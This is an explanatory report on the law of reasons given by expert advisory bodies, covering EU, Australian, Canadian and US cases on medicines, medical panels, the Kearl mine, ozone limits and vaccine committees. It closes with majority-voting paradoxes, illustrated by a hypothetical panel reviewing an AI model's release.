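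The Commission appealed, but in July 2003 the Court of Justice upheld the annulment. It agreed with the lower court that the Commission had no power to withdraw these licences, which national authorities had issued. It did not consider the other grounds, so it neither approved nor rejected what the lower court had written about reasons. The General Court has continued to use the test, for example in *Now Pharm* (2010), which concerned the committee that advises on medicines for rare diseases.

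### Mr Kocak's neck

The High Court of Australia set a different standard for Victoria's medical panels, whose opinions courts must accept, in *Wingfoot Australia Partners Pty Ltd v Kocak* (2013). Eyup Kocak hurt his neck at work in October 1996. In 2009, after his symptoms had worsened, he claimed compensation and separately asked for permission to sue his employer for damages. The magistrates' court dealing with the compensation claim sent three questions to a panel of a musculoskeletal physician, a neurosurgeon and an orthopaedic surgeon. They examined him, looked at an x-ray and an MRI scan, and read his own doctors' reports. They concluded that he had suffered a soft-tissue injury in 1996, that it had healed, and that it was unrelated to his present neck condition, which they accepted was significant.

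The panel's six-page statement of reasons listed the medical reports and summarised both sides' submissions. But a neurosurgeon engaged by Mr Kocak had written that the accident might have caused a disc in Mr Kocak's neck to prolapse or aggravated existing degeneration of his spine. The panel did not respond to this opinion. If the neurosurgeon was right, the injury had gone beyond soft tissue, and it hardly mattered that the soft tissue had healed.

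Mr Kocak wanted the opinion quashed because his employer planned to argue that it also settled the damages case. The first judge found the reasons adequate, but Victoria's Court of Appeal disagreed and quashed the opinion. It thought a panel's opinion was binding on every question under the compensation Act, and that this made the panel's job much like a judge's. A judge who rejects an expert's evidence has to say why, so the Court of Appeal held that the panel had to give "a comprehensible explanation for rejecting those expert medical opinions".

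The High Court of Australia rejected both the premise and the comparison with a judge. The opinion was binding only in the compensation claim for which the magistrates had requested it. A judge chooses between the cases that the parties put forward, whereas panel members use their own expertise to form their own opinion. They may give weight to another doctor's report, but ruling on whether it is correct is not part of their job.

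The five judges therefore required the panel to explain "the actual path of reasoning" behind its opinion, in enough detail for a court to see whether the panel had made an error of law. The panel did not have to explain why it had not reached a different opinion, even one that another doctor held.

The court also argued that a statement meeting this standard lets an injured worker have an unlawful opinion set aside, and that requiring more would take up an expert body's time and money "for no additional legal benefit". This argument treats reasons mainly as something for judges to inspect. The court acknowledged that giving reasons can also discipline a decision-maker's thinking and build public confidence, but found such general points of little help in setting the standard under a particular statute.

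The least satisfying part of the judgment is its treatment of Mr Kocak's complaint. The panel had found that he suffered a soft-tissue injury, and the judges took this to imply a finding that he had suffered nothing else. They said a court needed no further explanation from the panel to decide whether the evidence permitted that finding. But the main dispute was whether the accident had damaged his spine, and the panel's reasoning on that point consists of one unstated step. Mr Kocak could not tell whether the three specialists thought his neurosurgeon had misread the scan or had given too much weight to the timing of the symptoms. The neurosurgeon had said only that the accident "may" have caused the damage, which perhaps made the panel's silence easier to excuse.

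The judges still left future claimants a way to challenge an opinion. The question put to a panel, and the way other doctors had approached it, might show that the panel must have taken a step it did not write down. If so, the statement does not give the panel's actual path of reasoning, and a court can quash the opinion. A panel therefore takes a risk if it records that it has "noted" a contrary report and then moves straight to its conclusion, because this does not show how it dealt with the report. The risk is greater if nobody could reach that conclusion without first deciding that the report was wrong.

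The consequences of inadequate reasons had also become more serious. Before 2010, a worker in Victoria had to ask a panel for its reasons, and if they were inadequate, the court would first order a better statement. Since the Act changed that year, panels have had to give reasons with every opinion, and failing to give adequate reasons is itself an error of law for which a court can quash the opinion. The change would not have helped Mr Kocak even if the panel's reasons had been inadequate. The magistrates had already dismissed his compensation claim with both sides' consent, so the opinion no longer had any legal effect for a court to remove.

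### What each standard would let through

It seems odd that a committee that only advises has to answer the companies' experts, while a panel whose opinion is final does not have to answer the worker's. Part of the explanation is that the Commission has to decide what to do about a drug it cannot assess itself, so it needs to know why its committee disagreed with the manufacturer's scientists. A magistrate who receives a panel's opinion has no such decision to make. But this argument overlooks the worker, who arguably needs an answer more than the Commission does, because nobody will reconsider the medical question in his compensation claim after the panel.

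In another respect the Australian standard is stricter, because *Wingfoot* requires a committee to give the argument its members actually used. The *Artegodan* test concerns what is in the opinion, so a committee might pass it with a sound argument that no member had in mind when voting. The table applies both standards to the heart drug from the start of this report, this time assuming that the committee had advised against the drug.

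| What the committee writes | Under *Artegodan* | Under *Wingfoot* |
|---|---|---|
| "The risks outweigh the benefits", and nothing else | Inadequate, because there are no findings to link to the conclusion | Inadequate, because there is no path of reasoning |
| A clear argument from the trial data, with no answer to the manufacturer's expert, who thought the same data favourable | Probably inadequate, if the disagreement is significant | Adequate, unless the silence suggests a missing step |
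| A clear argument that the committee's secretary devised after the vote | Possibly adequate, if nobody knows where it came from | Inadequate, if anyone can prove where it came from |

Outsiders usually could not prove where a committee's argument came from. This is hardest to prove when a court has found the original reasons missing and asked the committee to supply them, because by then the members know which conclusion they have to support.

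### The mine at Kearl

In one Canadian case, Imperial Oil wanted to open an oil-sands mine at Kearl, about 70 kilometres north of Fort McMurray in Alberta, and to keep mining until 2060. The federal and Alberta governments set up a joint review panel, which held 16 days of public hearings in November 2006. In February 2007 the panel recommended that the federal government authorise the mine, because it concluded that with the proposed safeguards the mine was not likely to cause "significant adverse environmental effects". Four environmental groups asked the Federal Court to review the report.

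The 1992 Act allowed the federal authorities to let a project go ahead if its effects were not likely to be significant. If the effects were likely to be significant, the authorities could allow the project only if those effects could be "justified in the circumstances", which is a political judgement. The panel found the mine's effects insignificant, so ministers did not have to defend them as justified.

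In *Pembina Institute for Appropriate Development v. Canada (Attorney General)* (2008), Justice Danièle Tremblay-Lamer of the Federal Court rejected most of the groups' case. She allowed the panel a good deal of uncertainty and found its approach to two issues reasonable. The panel had accepted a plan for artificial lakes in the old pits, although no such lake would operate until a mine had closed, and had recommended further tests. It had said little about the mine's effect on the yellow rail, a protected bird, but nobody knew how many lived nearby, and the panel had recommended surveys.

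The panel treated greenhouse gases differently. According to Imperial's own assessment, the mine would emit an average of 3.7 million tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent a year, equal to the emissions of 800,000 cars and 0.51 per cent of Canada's total. In its conclusions on air emissions, the panel listed Imperial's promises to reduce nitrogen oxides, encouraged the use of low-sulphur diesel and supported Alberta in setting "intensity targets" for greenhouse gases. It then concluded that the mine was not likely to have significant adverse effects on air quality.

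An intensity target limits emissions per barrel, so total emissions can still grow if production does. According to the evidence, emissions from the oil sands as a whole would keep rising under such targets. The panel did not explain how such a target could make emissions of 3.7 million tonnes a year insignificant.

Imperial argued that the panel had all the evidence before it and that the court should not insist on a particular form of report. The judge agreed that demanding an in-depth scientific explanation of every conclusion would be too much. The panel only had to "explain in a general way" why the effects would be insignificant, but it had not done so for greenhouse gases. She would normally have given great weight to such an expert panel's conclusions, but held that courts owe experts this deference only once the experts have set out their reasoning. She quoted the Canadian judge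 Roger Kerans, who had written that experts "are not very expert" if they cannot explain their conclusions to a fair-minded outsider.

She was also concerned that ministers could not make an informed decision about emissions whose effects nobody had explained to them. Under the Act, the panel assessed the science and the government decided questions of policy. By giving a conclusion without an explanation, the panel had cut this two-step process short.

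The judge's ruling makes a missing explanation easier to challenge than a poor one. She decided for herself whether the panel had given any rationale, because that was a question of law, but she asked only whether its assessment of the evidence was reasonable. The environmental groups had therefore argued that the panel gave no rationale. But the distinction also helps a panel that loses, because once it supplies some rationale, a court will examine that rationale less strictly.

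The judge thought it inappropriate to repeat the whole review because of one issue. She sent the matter back to the same panel and directed it to provide a rationale "for its conclusion" that the proposed measures would reduce the effects of the mine's greenhouse gases to insignificance.

### The permit and the second explanation

The federal cabinet approved the panel's report in August 2007. On 12 February 2008, while Justice Tremblay-Lamer was still considering her judgment, the fisheries minister gave Imperial a permit to disturb fish habitat, which in effect allowed work on the mine to begin. The judge ruled on 5 March. On 20 March the fisheries department told Imperial that the permit was void, and Imperial went to court the same day.

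On 14 May 2008, in *Imperial Oil Resources Ventures Limited v. Minister of Fisheries and Oceans*, Justice Douglas Campbell of the Federal Court ruled that Imperial's permit to disturb fish habitat was invalid. Justice Tremblay-Lamer had ordered only an explanation of the panel's reasoning about greenhouse gases, but Campbell held that the panel's report was incomplete without it. The cabinet therefore could not lawfully have approved the report, and the minister had no power to issue a permit based on it. The panel had to complete the report, the cabinet had to consider it again, and the minister would then have to issue a new permit if the mine was to go ahead. Imperial asked Campbell to use his discretion to let work continue, but he replied that there was no valid permit for him to preserve.

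The Joint Review Panel provided a rationale in its *Addendum to EUB Decision 2007-013* (2008), dated 6 May, the day before the hearing in Imperial's case began. One of the panel's three members had retired, and the other two had reconvened on 11 April. They took no new evidence or submissions.

The panel accepted that the mine would emit about 40 kilograms of carbon dioxide equivalent for each barrel, or 3.7 million tonnes a year, and called these emissions "considerable". But it had seen "very little evidence" that they would cause a significant adverse effect. Alberta's environment department had testified that it might require Imperial, as a condition of approval, to meet its target of 40 kilograms a barrel. The panel gave this significant weight because the department sets and enforces emission standards. It also listed a dozen measures Imperial had proposed, such as generating heat and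 electricity together and planning truck routes to save fuel, and thought most of them would probably bring emissions below 40 kilograms a barrel. It relied too on the rules Alberta was preparing for all large emitters, and wrote that its conclusion "has not changed".

The weak point is that Imperial's target of 40 kilograms was also its forecast, so a mine that met the target exactly would still emit the 3.7 million tonnes a year that the judge had asked about. The panel expected Imperial's measures to do better, but did not estimate by how much or say what level of emissions would count as insignificant.

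The environmental groups made much the same complaint two days later, in the Pembina Institute's *Kearl Panel Fails to Answer Federal Court's Questions* (2008). They said the panel had accepted the province's endorsement of the target at face value and had not explained why a target that let emissions grow would make them insignificant. They also accused it of confusing greenhouse gases with the pollutants that cause smog. That charge is only partly fair, because although the panel wrote at length about nitrogen oxides, it explained that its original conclusion had covered all air emissions, and it discussed greenhouse gases separately. The groups also objected that the panel had relied on company-wide programmes unrelated to the mine. The panel did describe Imperial's corporate energy-efficiency programme as part of "an effective surrogate" for the greenhouse-gas plan that Imperial had not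 written, but then said it could not count the programme as a mitigation measure because its effect on the mine was unknown.

Despite the complaint, the federal government allowed the mine to proceed on 5 June 2008, according to the public registry of the Impact Assessment Agency of Canada. The fisheries department issued a new permit the next day, reportedly on identical terms, according to *Back on track to socio-ecological ruin* (2008), a post on ABlawg, the University of Calgary law faculty's blog. The mine started operating in 2013 (Graeber, *Imperial Oil Sets Production Record*, 2025). It averaged 259,000 barrels a day in the first quarter of 2026, according to company results published by the BOE Report (2026).

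### Reasons written after the conclusion

Kearl is a strong example for anyone who thinks remittal is pointless. Justice Tremblay-Lamer told the panel which conclusion it had to explain, and two of the people who had reached it did so in less than four weeks, without hearing from anyone or changing anything. Three months after the environmental groups won their case, Imperial had its permit back. On this view, remittal only invites after-the-fact justification, because a committee that has publicly committed itself will look for an argument that supports its conclusion, and a competent committee can nearly always find one.

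The addendum does little to dispel the suspicion. The panel wrote that it was trying to "enhance and reformat its views to better communicate its rationale", and it said that several factors had played a part in its original conclusion. *Wingfoot* would require the panel to make this claim, but an outsider cannot check it without notes or drafts from early 2007. The retired member may have had other reasons. Oddly, the panel also described Alberta's rules for large emitters as still under development, although they had been in force since July 2007. Perhaps the two members were trying to reconstruct what they had known when they first reported, which would be to their credit, but they did not say so.

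In the London fire-fighters' case, Mr Justice Stanley Burnton refused to rely on the government's late explanation. English judges generally let a public body clarify its reasons after a challenge, but are wary of letting it replace them with new ones. In the Kearl case, by contrast, the judge had asked for the later explanation.

Even so, the addendum was useful. Until then, the environmental groups could object only that the panel had given no explanation. Now they could see that it had relied on a target of 40 kilograms a barrel, on the province's support for that target and on rules that it thought were still to come, and they could attack each of these. They found the weakest point in two days. The cabinet, which had to decide again, could also see how much the panel's confidence depended on the province. A justification written afterwards may be a poor guide to what the panel was thinking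 in 2007, but other people can still test whether it is a good argument, which they could not have done if the court had left the original report alone.

This reply justifies remittal only as a way to make an argument public. It does not help someone who wants the committee to reconsider its conclusion, which depends on the wording of the court's order. Justice Tremblay-Lamer asked the panel for a rationale "for its conclusion", which, read literally, left it no room to report that it now considered the emissions significant. The Indian Supreme Court gave a broader order on the Mopa airport, telling the committee to reconsider, and the second recommendation at least came with further conditions.

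The US Supreme Court distinguishes between explaining an old decision and making a new one. *Department of Homeland Security v Regents of the University of California* (2020) concerned the government's decision to end a programme that protected people from deportation if they had come to the country as children. After a lower court found the explanation inadequate, a new Secretary of Homeland Security defended the decision with additional reasons. The Supreme Court held that the department could either elaborate on its original reasons, without adding new ones, or make a new decision for new reasons, following whatever procedure that required. Because the Secretary had chosen to stand by the old decision, the court disregarded her new reasons. The Kearl panel could not easily have taken the first option, because it had given no reasons on greenhouse gases to elaborate on. Under the American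 rule, it would have had to consider the question afresh.

Research on government agencies suggests that reconsideration often changes the result. Peter Schuck and Donald Elliott, in *To the Chevron Station* (1990), found that challengers obtained major changes in about 40 per cent of the cases that American federal courts had sent back to agencies. Robin Creyke and John McMillan, in *Judicial Review Outcomes* (2004), found that about 60 per cent of people who had won judicial review against Australian federal agencies eventually got a favourable decision. These figures cover every kind of legal error, and many of the agencies had to decide again, so they are weak evidence about the effect of orders that ask only for an explanation. They also concern decision-makers rather than expert advisers, who may be more attached to a scientific conclusion than an official is to an administrative decision.

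A court could go further and send the question to different experts, who would have no earlier conclusion to defend. That is fairly easy with a medical panel, since three other doctors can examine the same patient. At Kearl, new members would have had to master 16 days of hearings because of a gap in one part of a long report, and the judge understandably did not want that. She could still have told the existing panel to reconsider whether the emissions were significant and to give reasons for its answer. The same two people, with the same evidence, might well have found again that the emissions were not significant. But they could have found that they were, and ministers would then have had to decide whether the harm was justified.

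## What does a committee's explanation change for the body it advises?

The panel's failure to explain its conclusion about greenhouse gases delayed the Kearl mine by three months. In an American dispute over smog, a similar failure helped the government. A committee of scientists had recommended a limit on ozone without making clear why it chose that figure, so the agency it advised was free to set a weaker limit.

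The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) sets national limits for common air pollutants under the Clean Air Act. The primary limit for each pollutant protects people's health and must allow "an adequate margin of safety", though it may not be stricter than necessary. The secondary limit protects crops, forests, buildings and much else. In 1977 Congress created the Clean Air Scientific Advisory Committee to review the limits every five years and recommend changes. EPA does not have to follow the committee's recommendations, but if it proposes a limit that differs from them "in any important respect", it must explain why, both in the proposal and when it issues the final rule.

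This duty to give reasons for departing from the committee's advice is strong because people who challenge the limit can ask a court to enforce it. Congress also wanted the committee's views on the official record so that judges could consider them when reviewing EPA's actions.

### 0.070 or 0.075

In 1997 EPA set the primary limit for ozone at 0.08 parts per million, averaged over eight hours. The committee's ozone panel of 23 scientists reviewed that limit and told EPA in October 2006 that there was no scientific justification for keeping it. The panel unanimously recommended a new limit between 0.060 and 0.070. In March 2007 the committee wrote again, saying that "overwhelming scientific evidence" supported a limit no higher than 0.070. EPA agreed that 0.08 was too high, but a year later it chose 0.075, above the range the panel had recommended.

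The most direct evidence came from laboratory experiments in which William Adams exposed 30 healthy volunteers to measured amounts of ozone. The results at 0.08 parts per million were robust. At 0.06, a few volunteers, never more than six, lost at least a tenth of their lung function, which EPA considers harmful to people with asthma. Adams tested no concentrations between those two, so his experiments gave no direct evidence about effects at 0.070 or 0.075. The committee's scientists had mixed views of his work. One called the number of data points "pitiful", and another warned that the changes at 0.06 might be only normal variation.

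EPA also had more than 250 epidemiological studies, which compare ozone levels with illness across large populations. Some found a link well below 0.075, but EPA doubted that it could separate ozone's effects from those of other pollutants at such low levels. It reasoned that a limit below 0.075 would bring a significant further benefit only if the risks continued well below the levels in the main experiments and if ozone caused the illnesses in the population studies. It was "not prepared to make these assumptions". EPA added that the committee's recommendation appeared to mix science with policy, and that the final choice belonged to EPA's head.

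Mississippi and several industry groups sued because they thought the new limit too strict, while other states, New York City and a number of environmental and health groups sued because they thought it too lax. The case went to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington that had ruled on the Midland reactors in the 1970s. In *State of Mississippi v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2013), three judges rejected both sides' challenges to the primary limit, including the argument that EPA had not properly explained its departure from the committee's advice.

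### Why science needs a scientific answer

The judges held that the explanation EPA owed depended on the kind of advice it was rejecting. If EPA disagreed with the committee's science, it had to give "a sound scientific reason". If it accepted the science but disagreed about what to do, it could explain its policy considerations, and the court would check only that EPA had not acted arbitrarily or irrationally.

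Suppose the committee on the heart drug advises against giving it to patients over eighty. If its reason is that the drug will cause internal bleeding in one in fifty of them, the official can reject that factual claim only by finding something wrong with it. A better trial might, for instance, have found a rate of one in five hundred. But the committee's reason might be that the drug's benefits don't justify one bleed in fifty patients. The official can then accept the figure and still disagree. No trial could prove her wrong, and a cardiologist's training gives him no special authority on how much risk old people should take.

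The D.C. Circuit gave similar grounds for the distinction. Judges can check a factual claim against the evidence in the record, but they can't test a policy judgement that way. The court also reasoned that Congress had created the committee mainly to assess the effects of pollution, a role that would mean little if EPA could dismiss the committee's findings by announcing a different policy.

The judges recognized that an agency could abuse this rule by calling the science uncertain and then claiming the freedom that uncertainty allows. They wrote that whether the evidence is uncertain is itself a scientific question. EPA had not answered that question for 0.070 and had referred only in general terms to declining certainty below 0.075. This general explanation would have been "unacceptable" if the committee had concluded that ozone at 0.070 would probably harm people. EPA would then have had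 to show why the evidence could not support the committee's confidence, or accept the finding and explain why the effects were too mild to count as adverse. The same would have applied if the committee had admitted that the evidence was uncertain but had judged, as experts, that harm was likely.

The judges could not tell whether the committee meant that ozone at 0.070 would make people ill, or that nobody knew what it did at that level and a prudent regulator would go no higher. The court held that the committee "must be precise about the basis for its recommendations" if EPA is to explain its disagreement adequately. Because the committee had given no definite scientific conclusion about 0.070, the judges assumed that it had made a policy judgement about the margin of safety, and on policy they had to defer to EPA.

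### Had the committee been clear enough?

There is a good case that the committee presented its maximum of 0.070 as a scientific judgment rather than a preference about safety margins. It attributed the figure to "overwhelming scientific evidence". It had pointed out that some healthy volunteers suffered ill effects at 0.06, and that children and people with asthma react more strongly than healthy adults. A reader would probably conclude from those statements that the committee expected 0.070 to harm some people with asthma. The committee had also cited calculations in which the benefits of cutting ozone continued down to 0.064, the lowest level considered.

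But the committee had conceded in its first letter that "scientific uncertainty does exist" about the level that would fully protect health. The judges' reading of the letters is defensible, because the committee was much surer that 0.08 was too high than about any particular replacement.

The D.C. Circuit's decision to resolve the ambiguity in EPA's favour is harder to defend. EPA was best placed to clear it up, because it could have asked the committee what it meant before issuing the rule. Even in *Vermont Yankee*, the Supreme Court thought that the Atomic Energy Commission might have been able to send a report back to its advisers for clarification. An agency that suspects its advisers have a scientific objection now has some reason not to ask them, since a clear answer would only give it more to rebut. This harms the people the committee was trying to protect, who had no control over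 how it worded its letters.

Craig Oren, a law professor at Rutgers, criticised a different part of the case in The Regulatory Review's *Agencies May Differ from their Expert Scientific Panels*. As an environmental lawyer, he was inclined to let the committee's advice prevail whenever it was rational, because the committee is expert and shielded from political pressure. But he concluded, as an administrative lawyer, that politically accountable officials should decide, because the level of an air-quality limit is partly a policy choice and scientists' values count for no more than anyone else's.

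But Oren found EPA's own explanation unreasonable. EPA had declined to assume that health effects continue below the levels at which researchers had observed them, although specialists had known for decades that air pollutants have no risk-free level. He suspected EPA really meant that it had not decided whether the effects at low levels were bad enough to count as health effects. EPA could legitimately have decided, as a matter of policy, whether to count a few seconds of coughing or breathlessness in one asthmatic in a thousand. If Oren is right, EPA presented a judgement about severity as a doubt about the evidence, and the court accepted it because the committee had also failed to separate the two.

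### When the advisers name a figure

EPA did worse on the secondary limit, which protects plants. The committee had agreed unanimously that EPA should not protect vegetation by copying the limit for human health, and all but one of the panel's members wanted a limit based on total exposure over a growing season. They recommended a limit between 7 and 15 "ppm-hours", a unit that adds up exposure over time. EPA copied the health limit anyway, arguing that this would protect plants about as much as a seasonal limit of 21 ppm-hours, which its staff had considered but the committee had not recommended.

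The D.C. Circuit sent this part of the rule back to EPA, mainly because the agency had never decided, as the Act required, how much protection plants needed. The court also objected that EPA had compared the health limit with only one seasonal figure, when others in the recommended range would have protected plants better. It left the existing limit in force in the meantime because a weak limit was better than none.

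In 2015, after the next review, EPA adopted a primary limit of 0.070, the maximum the panel had recommended nine years earlier. The committee had meanwhile begun to distinguish its policy advice from its scientific advice. In 2014 it advised EPA that the science supported a limit between 0.060 and 0.070, and separately gave "policy advice" to go below 0.070 for the safety margin. Under the *Mississippi* rule, EPA could answer the policy advice with a policy explanation.

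In August 2019 the D.C. Circuit upheld the new primary limit and sent back parts of the secondary one (Environmental Law Reporter, *Murray Energy Corp. v. Environmental Protection Agency*, 2019). According to Legal Planet's commentary *Clearing the Air* (2019), the court found that EPA had adequately explained one refusal to follow the committee but not others.

The failures again concerned plants, and Midpage's case summary, *Murray Energy Corporation v. EPA*, describes two. EPA had used a benchmark averaged over three years without showing that it would protect plants from a single unusually damaging year. It had also set no level to prevent visible injury to leaves, although the committee considered such injury harmful and had recommended a level of about 10 ppm-hours to reduce it. EPA cited uncertainty, as it had over 0.075, but this time the court called its refusal to identify a level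 arbitrary.

The committee's clearer advice on leaf injury does not fully explain the different results. EPA had chosen a number for human health in 2008 but chose none for leaf injury, and a court could have objected to that omission even without the committee's advice. Still, the committee had stated its view of the harm and given a figure, so EPA could not treat the question as one on which the scientists had no definite opinion.

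### An antibiotic in animal feed

European judges had already considered a case in which the authorities were more cautious than their advisers, unlike the agency in the ozone case. Farmers used to add small doses of the antibiotic virginiamycin to feed to make animals grow faster. Denmark banned the practice in 1998, fearing that bacteria in the animals would become resistant, pass the resistance to bacteria in people and make related human medicines useless. The EU's Scientific Committee on Animal Nutrition examined the Danish evidence and concluded that virginiamycin posed no immediate risk to public health in Denmark. In December 1998 the Council of the EU, which represents the member states' governments, withdrew authorisation for it anyway, and the manufacturer, Pfizer, sued.

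The Court of First Instance decided *Pfizer Animal Health v Council* in September 2002, just over two months before it set out the "comprehensible link" test in *Artegodan*. It held that the scientific committee's opinion did not bind the Council, because scientists have expertise but no democratic mandate or political responsibility. An institution that rejects a scientific opinion must still give reasons that address the opinion's findings and are of at least a comparable scientific level. Pfizer lost because the court found that the Council had done this. The Council had relied on parts of the committee's own analysis and on reports by other specialist bodies, and the court accepted that it could act as a precaution before anyone had proved that antibiotic resistance spread from animals to people.

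The "comparable scientific level" requirement is close to the American rule in practice, though it sounds stricter because it makes no explicit exception for policy disagreements. The Council had to show, with proper scientific support, that the risk was more than hypothetical, and could then decide for itself how much risk to accept. It did not have to prove the committee wrong about the biology. EPA relied on uncertainty to justify a weaker limit than its advisers wanted, while the Council relied on it to justify a ban that its advisers thought the evidence did not support. In both cases, the decision-maker's freedom to depart from the advice depended on exactly what the committee had claimed to know.

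A political institution without a laboratory can usually reach a comparable scientific level only by borrowing other experts' work, so it may be tempted to look for experts who agree with it. Paskalev (2012), in *Taking Reasoning Seriously*, accepts that this is a real danger. When each side of a controversy has plenty of evidence but none of it is conclusive, officials can pick what suits them and justify the choice afterwards. He thinks the duty to give reasons can restrain them and treats *Pfizer* as an example of how.

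On his reading, the judges examined whether the institutions' reasoning was valid but not whether it was sound. An argument is valid if its conclusion follows from its premises, and sound if its premises are also true. Judges can test validity without training in microbiology. They can ask whether the authorities said which premises they relied on, whether the conclusion follows, and whether the authorities departed arbitrarily from the advice they had received. Scientists, companies and other critics can then challenge the premises.

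A test of validity alone would pass a valid argument based on bad science, and the court in *Pfizer* did at least look at the evidence behind the Council's fears. But Paskalev's good reply is that stated reasons commit the people who give them. If a government subsidises strawberry farmers because strawberries are healthy, and researchers then find that they aren't, the government is under pressure to end the subsidy. If it had said that the purpose was rural development, the finding would not create that pressure.

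His real example is a genetically modified potato. The European Food Safety Authority, which advises the Commission, had said the potato was safe because it was very unlikely to spread resistance to certain antibiotics and because those antibiotics were unimportant in medicine. The World Health Organization then listed the same antibiotics as very important. The Authority kept its conclusion but now argued that either reason was enough on its own, and it lost much of its credibility as a result. If it had published only the conclusion, few people outside it would have realised that the World Health Organization's list mattered. An official who has her committee's reasons can likewise tell which new findings should lead her to consult it again.

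### Replacing the advisers

Rules about departing from advice do less to constrain a decision-maker who can choose advisers who will agree. Legal Planet noted in 2019 that the first Trump administration had tried to fill the air-quality committee with scientists friendly to industry, although it still had trouble getting their support for some of its plans. The second Trump administration went much further with vaccines.

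The Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices (ACIP) has advised the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) on vaccines since the 1960s. On 9 June 2025 the Health Secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., dismissed all 17 of its members, and two days later began appointing replacements. The American Academy of Pediatrics and other medical groups challenged these actions and several changes to vaccine policy. *Memorandum and Order on Plaintiffs' Motion for Preliminary Injunction*, by Brian Murphy (2026), the federal judge in Boston who heard the case, gives the fullest account of the dispute.

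The Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices (ACIP) had adopted a written procedure, the evidence-to-recommendation framework, meant to help members get from the evidence to a decision and to show outsiders what else influenced them. When ACIP considered extending the human papillomavirus vaccine to adults aged 27 to 45, the framework revealed uncertainty about the size of the public-health problem, benefits that varied from person to person, and the high cost of vaccinating everyone. The CDC therefore did not recommend routine vaccination for this age group and left the choice to each patient and doctor, a category called shared clinical decision-making.

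A committee that works this way would probably satisfy the D.C. Circuit's demand for precision. The CDC's director can see that cost played a part in the advice. If she thinks the money well spent, she can disagree without disputing the medical evidence. A doctor with a 40-year-old patient can see that the benefit depends on the individual and ask about the patient's circumstances.

In May 2025, shortly before he dismissed ACIP's members, Kennedy ordered the CDC to stop recommending COVID vaccines for pregnant women and healthy children. The government does not dispute that nobody consulted ACIP. The medical groups allege that the order also bypassed the framework. The CDC moved the children's vaccine into the shared-decision category. Until then, that category had contained only four vaccines, and ACIP had applied the framework before each was added. The groups say the CDC explained its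 thinking and issued guidance for doctors in all four cases, but did neither for the COVID vaccine.

The new committee then took three votes that the medical groups also challenged. In June it recommended removing thimerosal, a mercury-based preservative, from flu vaccines. In September it moved COVID vaccination for adults and children to shared decision-making. In December it voted eight to three to leave hepatitis B vaccination to individual choice for newborns whose mothers have tested negative for the virus. Each vote led to changes in the CDC's official schedules. The medical groups argue that the votes were arbitrary and allege that members and invited speakers made inaccurate or misleading claims before each one.

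In January 2026 the CDC cut the number of vaccines it routinely recommended for children from seventeen to eleven, on the advice of the heads of three other health agencies. ACIP, the CDC's vaccine advisory committee, had no part in most of these changes, although the assessment behind them cited two of the committee's votes.

### What the courts had decided by late 2026

The government's main defence was that judges could not review the schedules at all, because they were only recommendations and the law left their content to the agency. When asked whether a court could review a federal policy of encouraging people to catch measles, its lawyer said no. Murphy disagreed with the government's defence because the schedules determine which vaccines insurers must cover for free and affect doctors' legal liability, so changing them has legal consequences. He also reasoned that several statutes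 refer to ACIP's recommendations by name, which would be pointless if the CDC could act without the committee. He held that the CDC must at least consider ACIP's recommendations before it adopts a schedule, and that the January changes were therefore probably unlawful.

After reviewing each new member's qualifications, the judge issued a provisional order on 16 March 2026, pending a full decision. According to the government's *Defendants Motion to Expedite Appeal* (2026), the order suspended 13 of 15 appointments, the January changes, and votes the CDC had adopted from three ACIP meetings.

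Murphy began his ruling by identifying two likely violations, the replacement of the committee without proper screening and the January changes made without consulting it. Because these concern who gave the advice and whether the CDC asked for it, they don't establish that a properly appointed committee must use the framework, which is ACIP's own procedure, or that its votes are unlawful without written reasons. Someone who objected only to missing reasons would have to challenge the CDC's decision to adopt the vote. If the committee gave no reasons that the CDC could adopt, the CDC must supply its own.

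The government appealed in April, but only against the suspension of the 13 members. At the hearing on 6 October, some of the appeal judges had doubts about how Murphy had written that part of his order. According to the Cyprus Mail's *US appeals court weighs block on Kennedy’s vaccine panel appointments* (2026), Chief Judge David Barron said it did not explain why the law authorised or justified blocking the appointees, and he found it hard to know what harm the suspension was meant to address. Murphy's ruling, which faulted the government for ignoring proper procedure, may therefore be overturned in part because it lacked reasons.

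By mid-November, the appeal was still undecided and ACIP had not met since March. *Health Officials Miss Childhood Vaccine Safety Report Deadline*, a blog post Jaxen wrote at that time opposing the suspension, counted three cancelled meetings and gave the next date as February 2027. Because the government did not contest the suspension of the votes, the appeal will not settle whether the committee had adequate grounds for those votes. That question could still come up in the district court's final judgment.

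## What if members agree on the conclusion for different reasons?

The D.C. Circuit told the air-quality committee to be precise about the basis for its recommendations, but members often agree on a recommendation for different reasons. Two cardiologists may both vote for the heart drug, one because she thinks the liver damage was a coincidence and the other because he expects blood tests to catch it in time. Sometimes most members support a conclusion even though no single reason for it has majority support.

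Suppose an AI developer asks three outside reviewers whether it may release a new model. The developer's policy allows release if the model is too weak to do serious harm, or if its safeguards, such as filters that block dangerous requests, hold against people who try to get round them. Member A thinks the model is too weak to do serious harm but doesn't trust the safeguards. Member B thinks the model could do serious harm but trusts the safeguards. Member C thinks that the model could do serious harm and that the safeguards will fail.

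| | Too weak to do serious harm? | Safeguards hold? | Release acceptable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Member A | Yes | No | Yes |
| Member B | No | Yes | Yes |
| Member C | No | No | No |
| Majority | No, 2–1 | No, 2–1 | Yes, 2–1 |

No member has made a mistake in logic, and two of the three sincerely think the release is acceptable. But the panel cannot give a reason for its approval that most of its members believe. Saying that the model is too weak would misreport the panel's view, and so would saying that the safeguards hold. The panel could truthfully write that most members think one ground or the other is met, but that only repeats the developer's policy. Anyone who combined the majority's views on the two grounds would conclude that the panel had refused to approve the release.

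### When both grounds are necessary

The legal scholars Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager identified this problem in courts with several judges. *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (List and Pettit, 2002) retells one of Kornhauser and Sager's examples. A defendant is liable only if there was a valid contract and he broke it. One judge finds a valid contract but no breach, another finds a breach but no valid contract, and the third finds both. Most of the judges find a valid contract and most find a breach, yet the defendant wins by two to one because only one judge finds both. Lawyers call this the doctrinal paradox. List and Pettit call the general problem the discursive dilemma, because it can arise in any group that tries to reason its way to a conclusion.

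A more cautious policy might require both grounds, so that the safeguards would still protect the public if a release panel had underestimated the model. The panel would face the same difficulty under that policy.

| | Too weak to do serious harm? | Safeguards hold? | Release acceptable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Member D | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Member E | Yes | No | No |
| Member F | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes, 2–1 | Yes, 2–1 | No, 2–1 |

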